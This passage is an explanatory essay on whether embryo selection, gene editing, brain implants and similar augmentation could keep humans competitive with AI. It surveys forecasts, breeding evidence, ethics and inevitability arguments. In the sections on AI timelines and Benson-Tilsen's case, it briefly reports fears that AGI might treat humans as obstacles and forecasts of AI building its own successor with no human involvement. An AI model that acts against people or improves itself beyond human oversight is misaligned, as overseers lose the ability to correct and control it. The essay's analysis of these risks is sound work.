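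The missing step is growing human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported healthy mice from eggs grown entirely in a dish. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group made eggs from the cells of male mice, and 630 embryos produced seven pups. Human cells are proving much harder. In 2025 a team in Oregon placed the nuclei of human skin cells in donated eggs and got the eggs to discard half the chromosomes, as an egg must. About 9 percent of the 82 eggs developed for several days after fertilisation, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also needs a donated egg for every attempt, so it would not supply thousands of eggs.

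Hayashi estimated in 2025 that his laboratory was about seven years from producing viable human eggs and sperm. Even if he is right, somebody would still have to show that the resulting children were healthy before repeating the process ten times.

### Editing embryos

Editing would not be limited to the variants two parents have. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, twins whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He changed one gene and did not reproduce the natural variant he was aiming for.

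Raising intelligence substantially through editing would take hundreds of edits. Suppose 10,000 common variants have equal effects, the better and worse versions of each are equally common, and together they account for 31 percent of the variance in IQ. Replacing one worse copy with a better one would then add about 0.12 points, so raising IQ by 50 points would take about 420 edits. Real effects are unequal, so starting with the largest would reduce the number. The average person in this example has 10,000 worse copies, and replacing them all would add nearly 1,200 points. Hsu's estimate of 100 standard deviations comes from a similar calculation.

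Editing also requires more precise knowledge than selection does. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so an association study can usually identify a stretch that matters but not the exact letter responsible. That is enough for choosing among embryos, because an embryo that inherits the stretch inherits the responsible letter with it. Editing requires finding that letter, since changing a nearby one does nothing useful. If one guess in three were correct, achieving the effect of the 420 edits would take 1,260.

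Editing would also have to be extremely accurate. If each edit carried a 1 percent risk of an unwanted change elsewhere, an embryo with 420 edits would have a 1.5 percent chance of escaping them all. The older form of CRISPR, which cuts both strands of the DNA, can cause greater damage. In 2020 Zuccaro and colleagues found that human embryos often lost part or all of the chromosome targeted for repair. Newer methods change single letters without cutting both strands. Laboratories could also edit stem cells, check their DNA, keep only the good ones and turn those into eggs or sperm, but that last step, which repeated selection also needs, is still missing.

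Nobody has shown that a human embryo can receive hundreds of accurate edits and develop into a healthy child. In a 2025 paper on editing embryos to prevent disease, Visscher and colleagues wrote that experts expect editing at many sites to become feasible within three decades.

### Editing adults

Editing adults' genes would be the fastest genetic route if it worked, because there would be no wait for a child to grow up. Two writers using the names GeneSmith and kman made a detailed case for it on LessWrong in 2023. They suggested using modified viruses or tiny fat particles to deliver editing tools to the brain and change many genetic variants in each cell.

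Doctors have begun to edit genes in organs other than the brain. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia corrected one DNA letter in the liver cells of a baby with a rare disease. The liver is an easy target because it filters the blood and takes up the particles that carry the editing tools. The brain has a barrier that keeps most such particles out. Viruses can also carry the tools, but the immune system may attack a virus when doctors use it again. Reaching half the cells and making half the intended changes in each would deliver perhaps a quarter of the effect.

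Timing is a harder problem to solve. Many of the variants linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is growing, before birth and in early childhood, so changing them in an adult could have little effect. Scientists don't know how much adults could still benefit, and no experiment has raised an adult's intelligence by editing genes.

### Can the effects add up to 50 points?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the LessWrong writer who appealed to Algernon's law, estimates that strong genetic methods could add about 50 IQ points. That would take an average child to 150, which about one person in 2,300 reaches. It would be by far the largest gain from any method of changing people, but only a little over half of the six standard deviations an average person would need to pass the best unaided mind.

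An estimate this large depends on adding up small effects far beyond the range where anyone has measured them. On Nucleus's claimed score, 50 points corresponds to 7.6 SDs above the population average. Only about one person in 100 trillion would score that high by chance, so probably nobody who has ever lived would have. With a score that perfectly captured the effects of all common variants, 50 points would correspond to about 6 SDs, a level that perhaps eight people alive today would exceed. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, almost all of whom must have been within 4 SDs of the average.

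There is good evidence that the effects of variants add up within that range, since models that sum them predict most traits about as well as models in which variants interact. But almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch, so a fit between −4 and +4 can't show whether they still do at 7.6. For example, a little more growth in some part of the brain might help, but much more might cause epilepsy.

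Animal and plant breeding is the best evidence that selection can keep raising a trait beyond its original range. Breeders at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oil in 1896, and over about a hundred generations they raised its oil content from about 5 percent to more than 20, far above that of any plant in the original field. Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, and at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much.

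These examples show that summed genetic effects can carry a trait well past its old limits. But the breeders raised and measured every generation and discarded combinations that did badly. An embryo with 420 edits would carry a combination that nobody had tested this way. The chickens bred for size also developed lameness and heart trouble, and size is a simpler trait than mathematical ability.

A breeding experiment on a trait closer to intelligence was less encouraging. From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats according to how well they learned a maze. After about seven generations, nearly all the "bright" rats beat nearly all the "dull" ones. In 1949 Searle gave both lines a wider set of tests, and the bright rats were not generally better. The two lines seemed to differ partly in how much they wanted food and how easily the equipment frightened them. Anyone who selects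 hard on a short reasoning test similarly risks improving scores on that test without raising general intelligence.

A gain of 50 points is possible in principle, and a gain well beyond 7 is likely if the technical steps ever work. The 50-point figure is much less certain than the figures for choosing among ten embryos, where the children stay well within the existing human range.

### The ethical dispute

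The most immediate objection to embryo selection is safety, because IVF carries medical risks that a couple who could conceive without it would take on only to select an embryo. The Niche's *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) criticises companies for marketing this kind of elective IVF. ASRM warns that people may also go through extra cycles to get a better-scoring embryo. Lucky Sekhon, a fertility doctor in New York, told Axios (2025) that polygenic screening was "not ready for prime time" and gave most people no real advantage. The safety objection is much weaker for couples who need IVF anyway and have to choose an embryo somehow.

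Many genes affect several traits, so selecting for one trait can change others, and larger changes bring larger side effects. If a score for intelligence has a correlation of 0.2 with a score for some unwanted trait, picking the best of ten embryos raises the unwanted score by about 0.2 SD. A 50-point change on Nucleus's claimed score would raise it by about 1.5 SD. Defenders reply that parents can look at several scores at once, and that genetic variants for higher intelligence tend to go with better health. Both points are fair for small gains. For large gains, both the benefit and the harm are uncertain because estimating them requires extrapolation.

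A child can't consent to being selected or edited. For selection, one reply is that the choice is hard to call a wrong to her, because she would not exist if her parents had chosen a different embryo. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this as the non-identity problem. The reply fails for editing, which changes an embryo that might have become a healthy child anyway, and her own children could inherit the changes. It also doesn't answer ASRM's worry that parents who paid for a high score may push a child towards a life she doesn't want. Parents do that without genetic tests, but a company's score may make them more stubborn.

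Critics also worry about unequal access. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, one patient said she had spent about $10,000 on screening with Nucleus, and ASRM notes that insurance doesn't cover such tests. The tests are also less accurate outside European populations, an inequality that money can't fix. Supporters answer that prices fall and that governments could pay for screening, as some already do for IVF. An advantage of 3 points per child is small compared with differences in schooling. If repeated selection gave paying customers 50 points, Vinge's "rather sinister elite" would be a much more realistic fear.

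The history of eugenics makes many people suspicious of genetic selection and editing. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many because officials had judged them feeble-minded, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 before it began its mass murders. Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* reports that Eric Turkheimer, a behavioural geneticist, has called Nucleus and its rivals "new eugenics companies". Sadeghi replied that "best" means using science to reduce disease risk, and that predicting height is optional. But he also advertises a product by its effect on IQ, which his reply doesn't address.

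A better defence is that governments forced the old eugenics on people, while parents now choose for themselves. The philosopher Julian Savulescu went further in 2001, arguing that parents who select among embryos ought to choose the child likely to have the best life. Critics reply that even without force, many separate choices can lead disabled people to feel that society would prefer fewer of them. Critics on the right share this concern. In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) argue that screening stigmatises disability and erodes unconditional love.

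Sadeghi also told CBS News that choosing an embryo is not fundamentally different from choosing a partner who is tall or went to an Ivy League university. People do influence their children's genes that way, so the wish to do so isn't new. But Jim Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, points out that someone can live perfectly well being short, bald and slightly below average in intelligence. He sees a medical purpose in preventing a serious disease but not in adding a few IQ points. Someone who thinks the world badly needs more brilliant scientists will weigh these arguments differently, but raising one child's IQ by 3 points would do very little to meet that need.

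## Could augmented humans keep pace with AI?

Any method of making people more intelligent takes time to develop and more time to take effect, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Whether augmented people could keep up depends on how fast humans and AI each improve, as well as on how much each can improve in total.

A person could trivially keep up with AI by letting it make every decision for her. Her results would equal the machine's, but her own contribution, P − M, would be zero. The harder test is whether she would still add anything to what the machine could achieve alone.

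### How long each round takes

AI developers replace their models every few months. ARC Prize, which tests AI reasoning, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A company can run a finished model on thousands of computers at once, and the company learns within weeks how well the model works.

A child whose parents select or edit her as an embryo in 2028 will be 25 in 2053. If she then helps to develop a better method, the people who benefit from it will reach the same age in about 2078. An AI developer who released a model every six months would have released 50 by 2053. Nobody could copy the woman's abilities, since even a clone would have to grow up and go through school.

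Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote this kind of genetic enhancement, accepts most of this. In *FAQ*, his 2026 reply to people who think AI will arrive too soon for enhancement to help, he estimates a delay of 15 to 20 years or more while the children grow up. A commenter on *New cause area*, an appeal for work on human augmentation, estimates that an enhanced child would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher.

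| Method | Time between rounds | How a gain reaches more users | When developers learn whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Months | Copy the software | Within weeks |
| Brain implant | Possibly years for each tenfold increase in electrodes | One operation each | Months after surgery |
| Embryo selection or editing | 15 to 25 years | One pregnancy each | As the child grows up |

Repeated embryo selection in the laboratory could produce several rounds of genetic change before a single birth. That might make the first generation more intelligent, but its members would still have to grow up before they could help improve the method.

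Benson-Tilsen doubts that methods for adults are faster, even though they avoid the wait for children to grow up. Geneticists can learn from the billions of people who already carry different variants, but someone testing a new treatment on an adult brain might wait a year for one data point. Practice also raises test scores, which makes a real gain hard to detect, and animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it improves human reasoning. He expects the research to take decades unless there is a very large programme.

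That argument is strongest for surgery and gene editing. Pills have been limited by their small effects rather than by slow feedback, since researchers can test a pill or a piece of software on hundreds of people in a few weeks.

### What the forecasts allow

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. Metaculus, a site where volunteers make forecasts, has separate questions for two definitions. In July 2026, its forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a set of mostly written tests, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which also has to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

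The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the institute's survey from that April and May. The median answer was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions.

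The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the 80 percent chance of arrival this century by one half gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, though combining two medians this way is only approximate.

AI Futures, a group that models the automation of AI research, relies heavily on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AIs can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, they would double twice during a pregnancy.

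Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to arrive much later than most people who worry about AI do. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, written under his forum name, TsviBT (2023), he gave a 3 to 10 percent chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, another 40 to 45 percent over the following 45 years, and a median of about 2075. By AGI he means a machine that can work out how to work things out, and use the results to change the world on the scale that humans have.

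| Forecast | Median date | Age of a child born in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | Newborn |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, if before 2100 | 2047 | 19 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, if before 2100 | 2050 | 22 |
| TsviBT | About 2075 | 47 |

Some forecasts that give no exact date also leave little time for augmentation. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said its staff would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. Even on Ord's longer timeline, AGI could arrive while the child is still at school.

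A machine that matches professionals may not be better than the best humans. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge work to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields, and a 75 percent chance that it will take less than ten. If Metaculus is roughly right about 2032, the child would still be only 14 ten years later.

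A child selected in 2028 would also gain only a few IQ points, because the stronger methods don't exist yet. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), one reader guesses that strong genetic enhancement is about 50 years away, since doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up before trying larger changes. According to another comment, spending $200 million to $1 billion might produce the technology in 5 to 10 years. Even on that schedule, the first highly enhanced people would start work between about 2046 and 2061.

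### When improvement compounds

As with Engelbart's regeneration, a faster cycle leads to a runaway only if the problems don't get harder too quickly. A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose AI does all of AI research, and each doubling of the total research ever done doubles AI's research ability r times. Each doubling of ability then takes

2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes about eight and a half and the one after that six. If r is 1, every doubling takes twelve months. If r is one half, the second takes two years and the third takes four.

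Nobody knows r for AI research with any confidence, and it could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. The model also includes only thinking, so it misses other limits on research. A system with a hundred times as many ideas may still have to wait for enough chips to test them.

The same model applies to people, but with a long delay. Enhanced scientists might be good enough to make r larger than 1, so that each generation improved the method more than the last one did. But each generation would still need about 25 years to grow up, however intelligent its members were.

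AI research can compound before AI does all of it, but the remaining human work limits the pace. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the pace. Benson-Tilsen relies on this point when he argues that AI won't greatly speed up the most important research, because coding was never its main bottleneck.

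### AI doing AI research

AI laboratories report that AI is doing a fast-growing share of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, compared with less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate needs an outside check.

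OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of creating an automated research intern. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

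Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated about a 30 percent chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026).

So far, overall progress has not accelerated to match. Epoch's index sped up sharply in 2024 and has kept rising at roughly the same pace since. AI-written code is a poor explanation for that speedup, because Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code at the time. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

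This evidence is limited because most of the rise in AI-led work came in 2026, and the models that benefit most from it may not be out yet. Progress might also have slowed without AI's help, just as Hanson's chip designers needed ever better computers merely to maintain Moore's law. But a company can automate a quarter of its research without speeding up progress much, especially if that quarter was the easiest.

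Whether this counts as augmentation depends on what would happen if the people left. Without them, OpenAI's agents would fail at many of their longer tasks and nobody would set the research priorities, so the human contribution is still large. AI researchers are probably among the most augmented people in the world. If Clark's forecast comes true, the same laboratories will have moved from augmentation to AI in two or three years.

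This is also the closest thing yet to Engelbart's group of toolmakers who use each tool to build the next. These toolmakers are using their extra ability to build better AI, so the fastest augmentation available makes it harder for people to keep up with AI.

### Is augmentation the easier road?

Vinge's case for augmentation began with the point that it builds on a brain that already works. He wrote that progress in AI would often have uses in augmentation, and vice versa, and he did not want governments or universities to spend less on AI. If chatbots and coding agents count as augmentation, it has advanced very fast, but most of that progress came from building better machines, which he thought would be the harder approach.

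Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the physical limits of biological enhancement and machine intelligence. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through about two billion cycles. Signals travel along nerves at up to 120 metres a second, while electronic components can communicate at close to the speed of light. The skull also limits the size of the brain, whereas computer hardware can fill a large data centre. Bostrom concluded that machines have far greater potential, although he thought biological enhancement could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence.

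The speed advantage of processors over neurons is less decisive than it looks, because a processor cycle isn't equivalent to a thought and the brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once. Running a dog's mind ten million times faster, to adapt Vinge's example, would not make it a mathematician. Machines can also be copied and enlarged, which is a better reason to expect their intelligence to have a higher limit, since it doesn't depend on equating cycles with thoughts. But this doesn't establish when machines will reach that limit, and if AI had stalled in 2012, a slow biological method could have overtaken it.

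Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run MIRI's campaign against building superintelligence, reject the idea that augmented people could keep up. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, they say trying would be like building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. They argue that someone might eventually build a horse that could outrun a racing car, but engineers would build the car first. They add that if an implant let a person control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

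The cycle times support them as long as AI development continues freely. The car analogy doesn't show how soon AI will pass the best humans, and the invention of the car isn't evidence of how hard it is to build a mind. If Benson-Tilsen's dates are right, the first enhanced adults could arrive while people are still ahead of AI. They might keep up for a while, but AI would still have the faster cycle once it caught up.

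### Merging with AI

Supporters of brain interfaces propose merging human minds with AI. Musk told Urban that people could either become something like house cats to a superior intelligence or find a way to merge with it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that a merger was probably the best outcome, because two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict.

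Connecting an AI to a person doesn't give them the same goals. This weakens the appeal of the idea, which is that making an AI part of a person would give it less reason to compete with her. The AI could still do nearly all the thinking, as an engine does in a chess team, and a faster connection would not improve her judgement about when to overrule it. At around 10 bits per second, she could also approve only a tiny fraction of what a fast machine proposed.

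A link that improved thinking itself would be more promising. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* says the main difficulty is that nobody knows how to write software that transforms brain signals in a way that is useful to neurons. It suggests instead connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue and letting the neurons learn to use the link. Long-distance wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that such connections matter for intelligence.

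Benson-Tilsen guesses that an implant would need more than a million connections between areas of one brain to have a major effect, and that current devices provide fewer than 10,000. If the number of connections grew as slowly as the number of neurons scientists can record, a hundredfold increase would take 30 to 49 years. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so researchers can't simply add more of the same kind. Linking two people's brains might need only thousands of connections, so researchers could try it sooner, but he isn't sure it would make either person much better at hard problems.

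### Benson-Tilsen's case for a smarter generation

Benson-Tilsen worked at MIRI for seven years on how to make advanced AI safe, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else alive was intelligent enough to solve the problem. He now hopes that a more intelligent generation could. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he sees about a 20 percent chance that AGI will decide humans are in the way by 2050. That is close to his 2023 estimate for AGI arriving at all, which implies a chance of roughly 14 to 27 percent by 2050 if its 40 to 45 percent is spread evenly over 45 years.

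On those odds, an enhanced generation would have about a four in five chance of growing up in time. His main reason is that today's AI gets most of its abilities by copying what people have already written. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate about his views, he contrasts this with a child, who works out what a chair is largely by herself and only later learns the word. He thinks AI still lacks the ability to form new concepts from little experience, and that nobody knows how many more ideas it needs.

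AI's success on research-level mathematics challenges this view, since there were no published answers to copy. He could reply that mathematics has huge numbers of worked examples and quick ways to check an answer, which most research lacks. The two sides have not agreed on a test. His debate partner admits that his own expected date depends a good deal on whom he has talked to recently.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that slow methods are worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already. The chance of no AGI after n years is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is 12.9 percent after 40 years and 7.7 percent after 50. If enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and extra funding brings that forward to year 40, the chance of a catastrophe falls by about 5 percentage points. With a 10 percent chance each year,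 the reduction is still about 1 point.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had a one in five chance, the benefits would fall to 1 point and 0.2 points. The benefits also depend heavily on when AGI arrives. By the same formula, a 5 percent annual chance of AGI from 2026 leaves a one in four chance of reaching 2053 without it. At 10 percent, the chance is about one in 17. Benson-Tilsen concedes that his approach is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

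He wants many people to be seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 800 billion would reach by chance. The 50-point gain he estimates would take an average child less than halfway there. Children of exceptionally able parents would start higher but would still need much larger gains than anyone has demonstrated.

### Augmentation during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and they support augmentation as a way to use the time. Augmented people would then not have to keep pace with AI, but they would still have to solve the hard central problem of alignment, which means making an AI pursue goals that are good for people.

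Benson-Tilsen adds that a halt needs a purpose, because if nobody makes progress during it, people will face the same danger with the same abilities when it ends. If an enhanced generation is the way out of that danger, producing it a year sooner would be worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

A lack of intelligence might not be the obstacle. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. He concludes that choosing the right problem depends surprisingly little on intelligence. A few far more able people might still find ideas that millions of very bright people have missed, but only if they wanted to look for them.

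AI might also shorten the wait for augmentation. It already helps implants decode brain signals, and it could analyse genetic data or plan experiments on growing eggs from stem cells. But genetically enhanced children would still need years to grow up. The AI would also have to be limited for augmented people to keep up, because a system that could solve the main problems of brain science by itself would already be ahead of them. This reply is therefore strongest during a halt in AI development that leaves existing tools in use.

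Small gains could come much sooner than large ones, and they add up across a population. If everyone gained just 3 IQ points, the number of people above 160 would more than double. If only a tenth of people used a method that added half a standard deviation, the number would rise by about 60 percent. But if just one person in a hundred used a method that added three standard deviations, the number would be about fifty times as large.

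Small cognitive gains are worth having for their own sake, particularly cheap ones such as those from removing lead from water. But they don't necessarily lead to large ones. Combining better sleep with coffee, for example, can't produce a generation of extraordinary scientists. Taking more of a stimulant eventually makes people perform worse, and a treatment that repairs an impairment may do nothing for a healthy brain.

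### Could augmentation make the danger worse?

More intelligent people might build dangerous AI sooner, an objection Benson-Tilsen raises to his own project in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Inventing a new kind of AI depends heavily on difficult ideas, so brilliant people could speed it up a great deal. Persuading voters and negotiating treaties depend more on patient work and on giving people time to think. Augmentation could therefore help AI researchers more than the officials trying to control them.

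Extra talent may also help alignment research less than it helps research on making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can test an idea by experiment, and thousands of them can try different ideas at once. There are fewer useful experiments to run on the safety of a machine that doesn't exist yet, and researchers have to understand more of the problem before they start.

Augmentation research could help AI developers. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that half-understood findings about how the brain stores knowledge might inspire a better AI before anyone could use them in an implant. An incomplete computer simulation of a human brain would be riskier, because developers could run it on ever larger machines. Genetic selection carries less of this risk, since it can work without anyone learning how the brain thinks.

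In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen answers with a reversal test. Almost nobody thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence should help. But whether less intelligence would be safer is the point in dispute. A population in which no one could invent neural networks would face no danger from them, though it might be worse off in other ways.

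His better argument is that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, just as operating on a patient takes training that injuring her does not. If building some dangerous AI is easier than building a safe one, extra intelligence could matter more for safety. He also suggests that a world with many more brilliant scientists would have less need to risk using AI to find cures and develop new technology, but this would not stop a company or an army that wanted AI for profit or power.

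The danger also depends on who gets access. Benson-Tilsen argues that if augmentation were widely available, the majority could use its new abilities to restrain a reckless minority. If access were narrow, a small group could become intelligent enough to escape everyone else's control. Early on, highly enhanced people might also form a close community, share the same mistakes and persuade the public to trust them too much.

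Current funding gives some reason to worry that the same few people could control both strong enhancement and advanced AI if the two arrived together. According to Mother Jones, the backers of companies working on genetic optimisation include Altman, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who are also heavily invested in AI. This doesn't prove that access to enhancement will stay narrow, because rich investors often pay for technologies that later become cheap.

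## Is any of this inevitable?

Vinge claimed that superhuman intelligence, if possible, would happen even if every government feared it. Supporting that claim requires showing that no decision by governments, companies or voters would change the outcome. A rising trend or a confident forecast can't show that.

Supporters rely on two arguments, which have the same mathematical form. The first is that each advance is so valuable that refusing it only gives a rival the lead. The second is that there are several routes to superhuman intelligence, so a failure on one leaves the others open.

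### The arithmetic of many attempts

If n laboratories are trying, and each has a chance p of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds within T years is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>nT</sup>

If ten laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of succeeding each year, the chance that all ten fail for thirty years is 0.98<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.2 percent.

This works only if the attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that one obstacle stops them all, such as an unsolved scientific problem or a treaty that every country obeys. The chance of success then can't exceed 70 percent, however many laboratories try. In the table, the median wait is the time by which the chance of success reaches 50 percent.

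| Laboratories trying | Chance of success in 30 years | With a 30% chance of a shared obstacle | Median wait without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 70% | 3.4 years |
| 5 | 95% | 67% | 7 years |
| 2 | 70% | 49% | 17 years |
| 1 | 45% | 32% | 34 years |

If nine of the ten laboratories stop, the last may still succeed, as Vinge argued, but the median wait grows from 3.4 years to 34. A ban can therefore delay a technology for a generation even if it fails to prevent it. Vinge could reply that the last laboratory would attract the money and staff the others gave up. If that raised its chance of success to 10 percent a year, the median wait would fall to under seven years.

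Even without a deadline, success may not be certain, because the annual chance of success may change. Any fixed annual chance would add up to near certainty eventually. But a single laboratory that started at 2 percent a year, with its chance falling steadily by half every decade, would have only about a 26 percent chance of ever succeeding.

The case from Vinge's four routes is also weaker if a single obstacle could block several of them. If each route has a 60 percent chance of working when nothing blocks it, the chance that at least one works is 97 percent. A 30 percent chance that hardware progress stalls and blocks the three computer-based routes lowers this to 86 percent. If the stall would also block the biological route, the chance falls to 68 percent.

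Hardware has improved enormously since 1993, so it now looks much less likely to be the obstacle. The chance of an obstacle that nobody has identified is harder to estimate. Having many possible routes to superhuman intelligence doesn't settle the question, because a single obstacle could block them all. Alchemists in many countries tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and they all failed because no chemical reaction can change one element into another.

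### Kelly's five doubts

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the Wired editor who named the Maes-Garreau law, describes a panel of nine experts who all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away. He argues that this belief rests on five assumptions that lack evidence: AI is already improving exponentially, it will become general-purpose, silicon can reproduce human intelligence, intelligence can grow without limit, and enough intelligence would solve most problems.

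Kelly's objection to the first assumption has held up worst. In 2017 he could find no measure of AI's ability that doubled at regular intervals, only growth in the resources that went into it. Since then, METR's time horizons have doubled every few months, at least on software tasks.

Kelly also denies that intelligence is a single scale on which machines are rising towards a level above people. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make it superhuman. He expects AI to consist of many kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others, because a tool designed to do everything isn't the best at anything. Current systems fit this description fairly well. But a machine could be worse than people at some things and still be better at all the work that decides wars or drives research. A company can also run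 many specialised programs in one data centre, so it doesn't face the same compromises as the designer of a single all-purpose tool.

Kelly points out that in theory any computer can imitate any other, but the theory doesn't account for how long the imitation takes. He predicts that only something very like brain tissue, not silicon, could think like a person at a person's speed. His argument applies only to machines that copy human thinking, and a machine could surpass people without resembling them.

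He asks why human intelligence could not already be the upper limit. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since the limits on size and energy that shaped the human brain don't apply to a data centre.

Kelly's best argument is against "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take days or months to respond to an experiment, and physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a particle collider. This is a good reason to doubt that superhuman AI would cure cancer within a week of its arrival. The need for experiments may also slow AI research, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI will never exist.

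Kelly concedes that the chance is "greater than zero", though he calls it highly unlikely. He compares believers to the islanders in Micronesia who, after the Second World War, prayed for aircraft to return with more cargo. The comparison is about how people hold the belief and has no bearing on its truth. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton CITP's blog, finds his arguments unconvincing and calls it almost certain that machines will eventually surpass people. The two disagree about what is possible and likely, but both views leave open whether people could decide against building such a machine.

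### Would somebody else have invented it?

History offers some support for inevitability. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases of independent discovery or invention.

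The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggested that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers focus on the problem. He noted that people had been rediscovering this idea independently for centuries. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes Merton's bolder view that, for most discoveries made only once, someone else would have made the discovery if the first person had not.

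A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that counted both. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2 percent reported that someone else had already published the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of this happening over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Another study found that separate teams had worked on the same protein structure in 2.9 percent of cases.

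If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody else makes it in the next twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. So most discoveries are easy to miss. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, spent twenty years stuck on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve. When the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

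More people look for important discoveries. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If a discovery has a 10 percent chance of being made each year, the probability that nobody makes it within twenty years is 12 percent. Clancy concludes that major discoveries are likely to be made even if a particular researcher misses them, but minor ones may not be.

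Superhuman AI has more money and talent behind it than almost any other research goal. If OpenAI had never existed, another company would probably have built something like its models. People who call superhuman AI inevitable are at least right that no single inventor is essential.

But the lists include only inventions that worked, so they leave out goals that many people pursued and nobody reached. Also, nobody was trying to prevent the invention of calculus. Merton's second condition is that researchers pay attention to the problem, and laws, funding and professional disapproval can all affect whether they do.

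### Technologies that people held back

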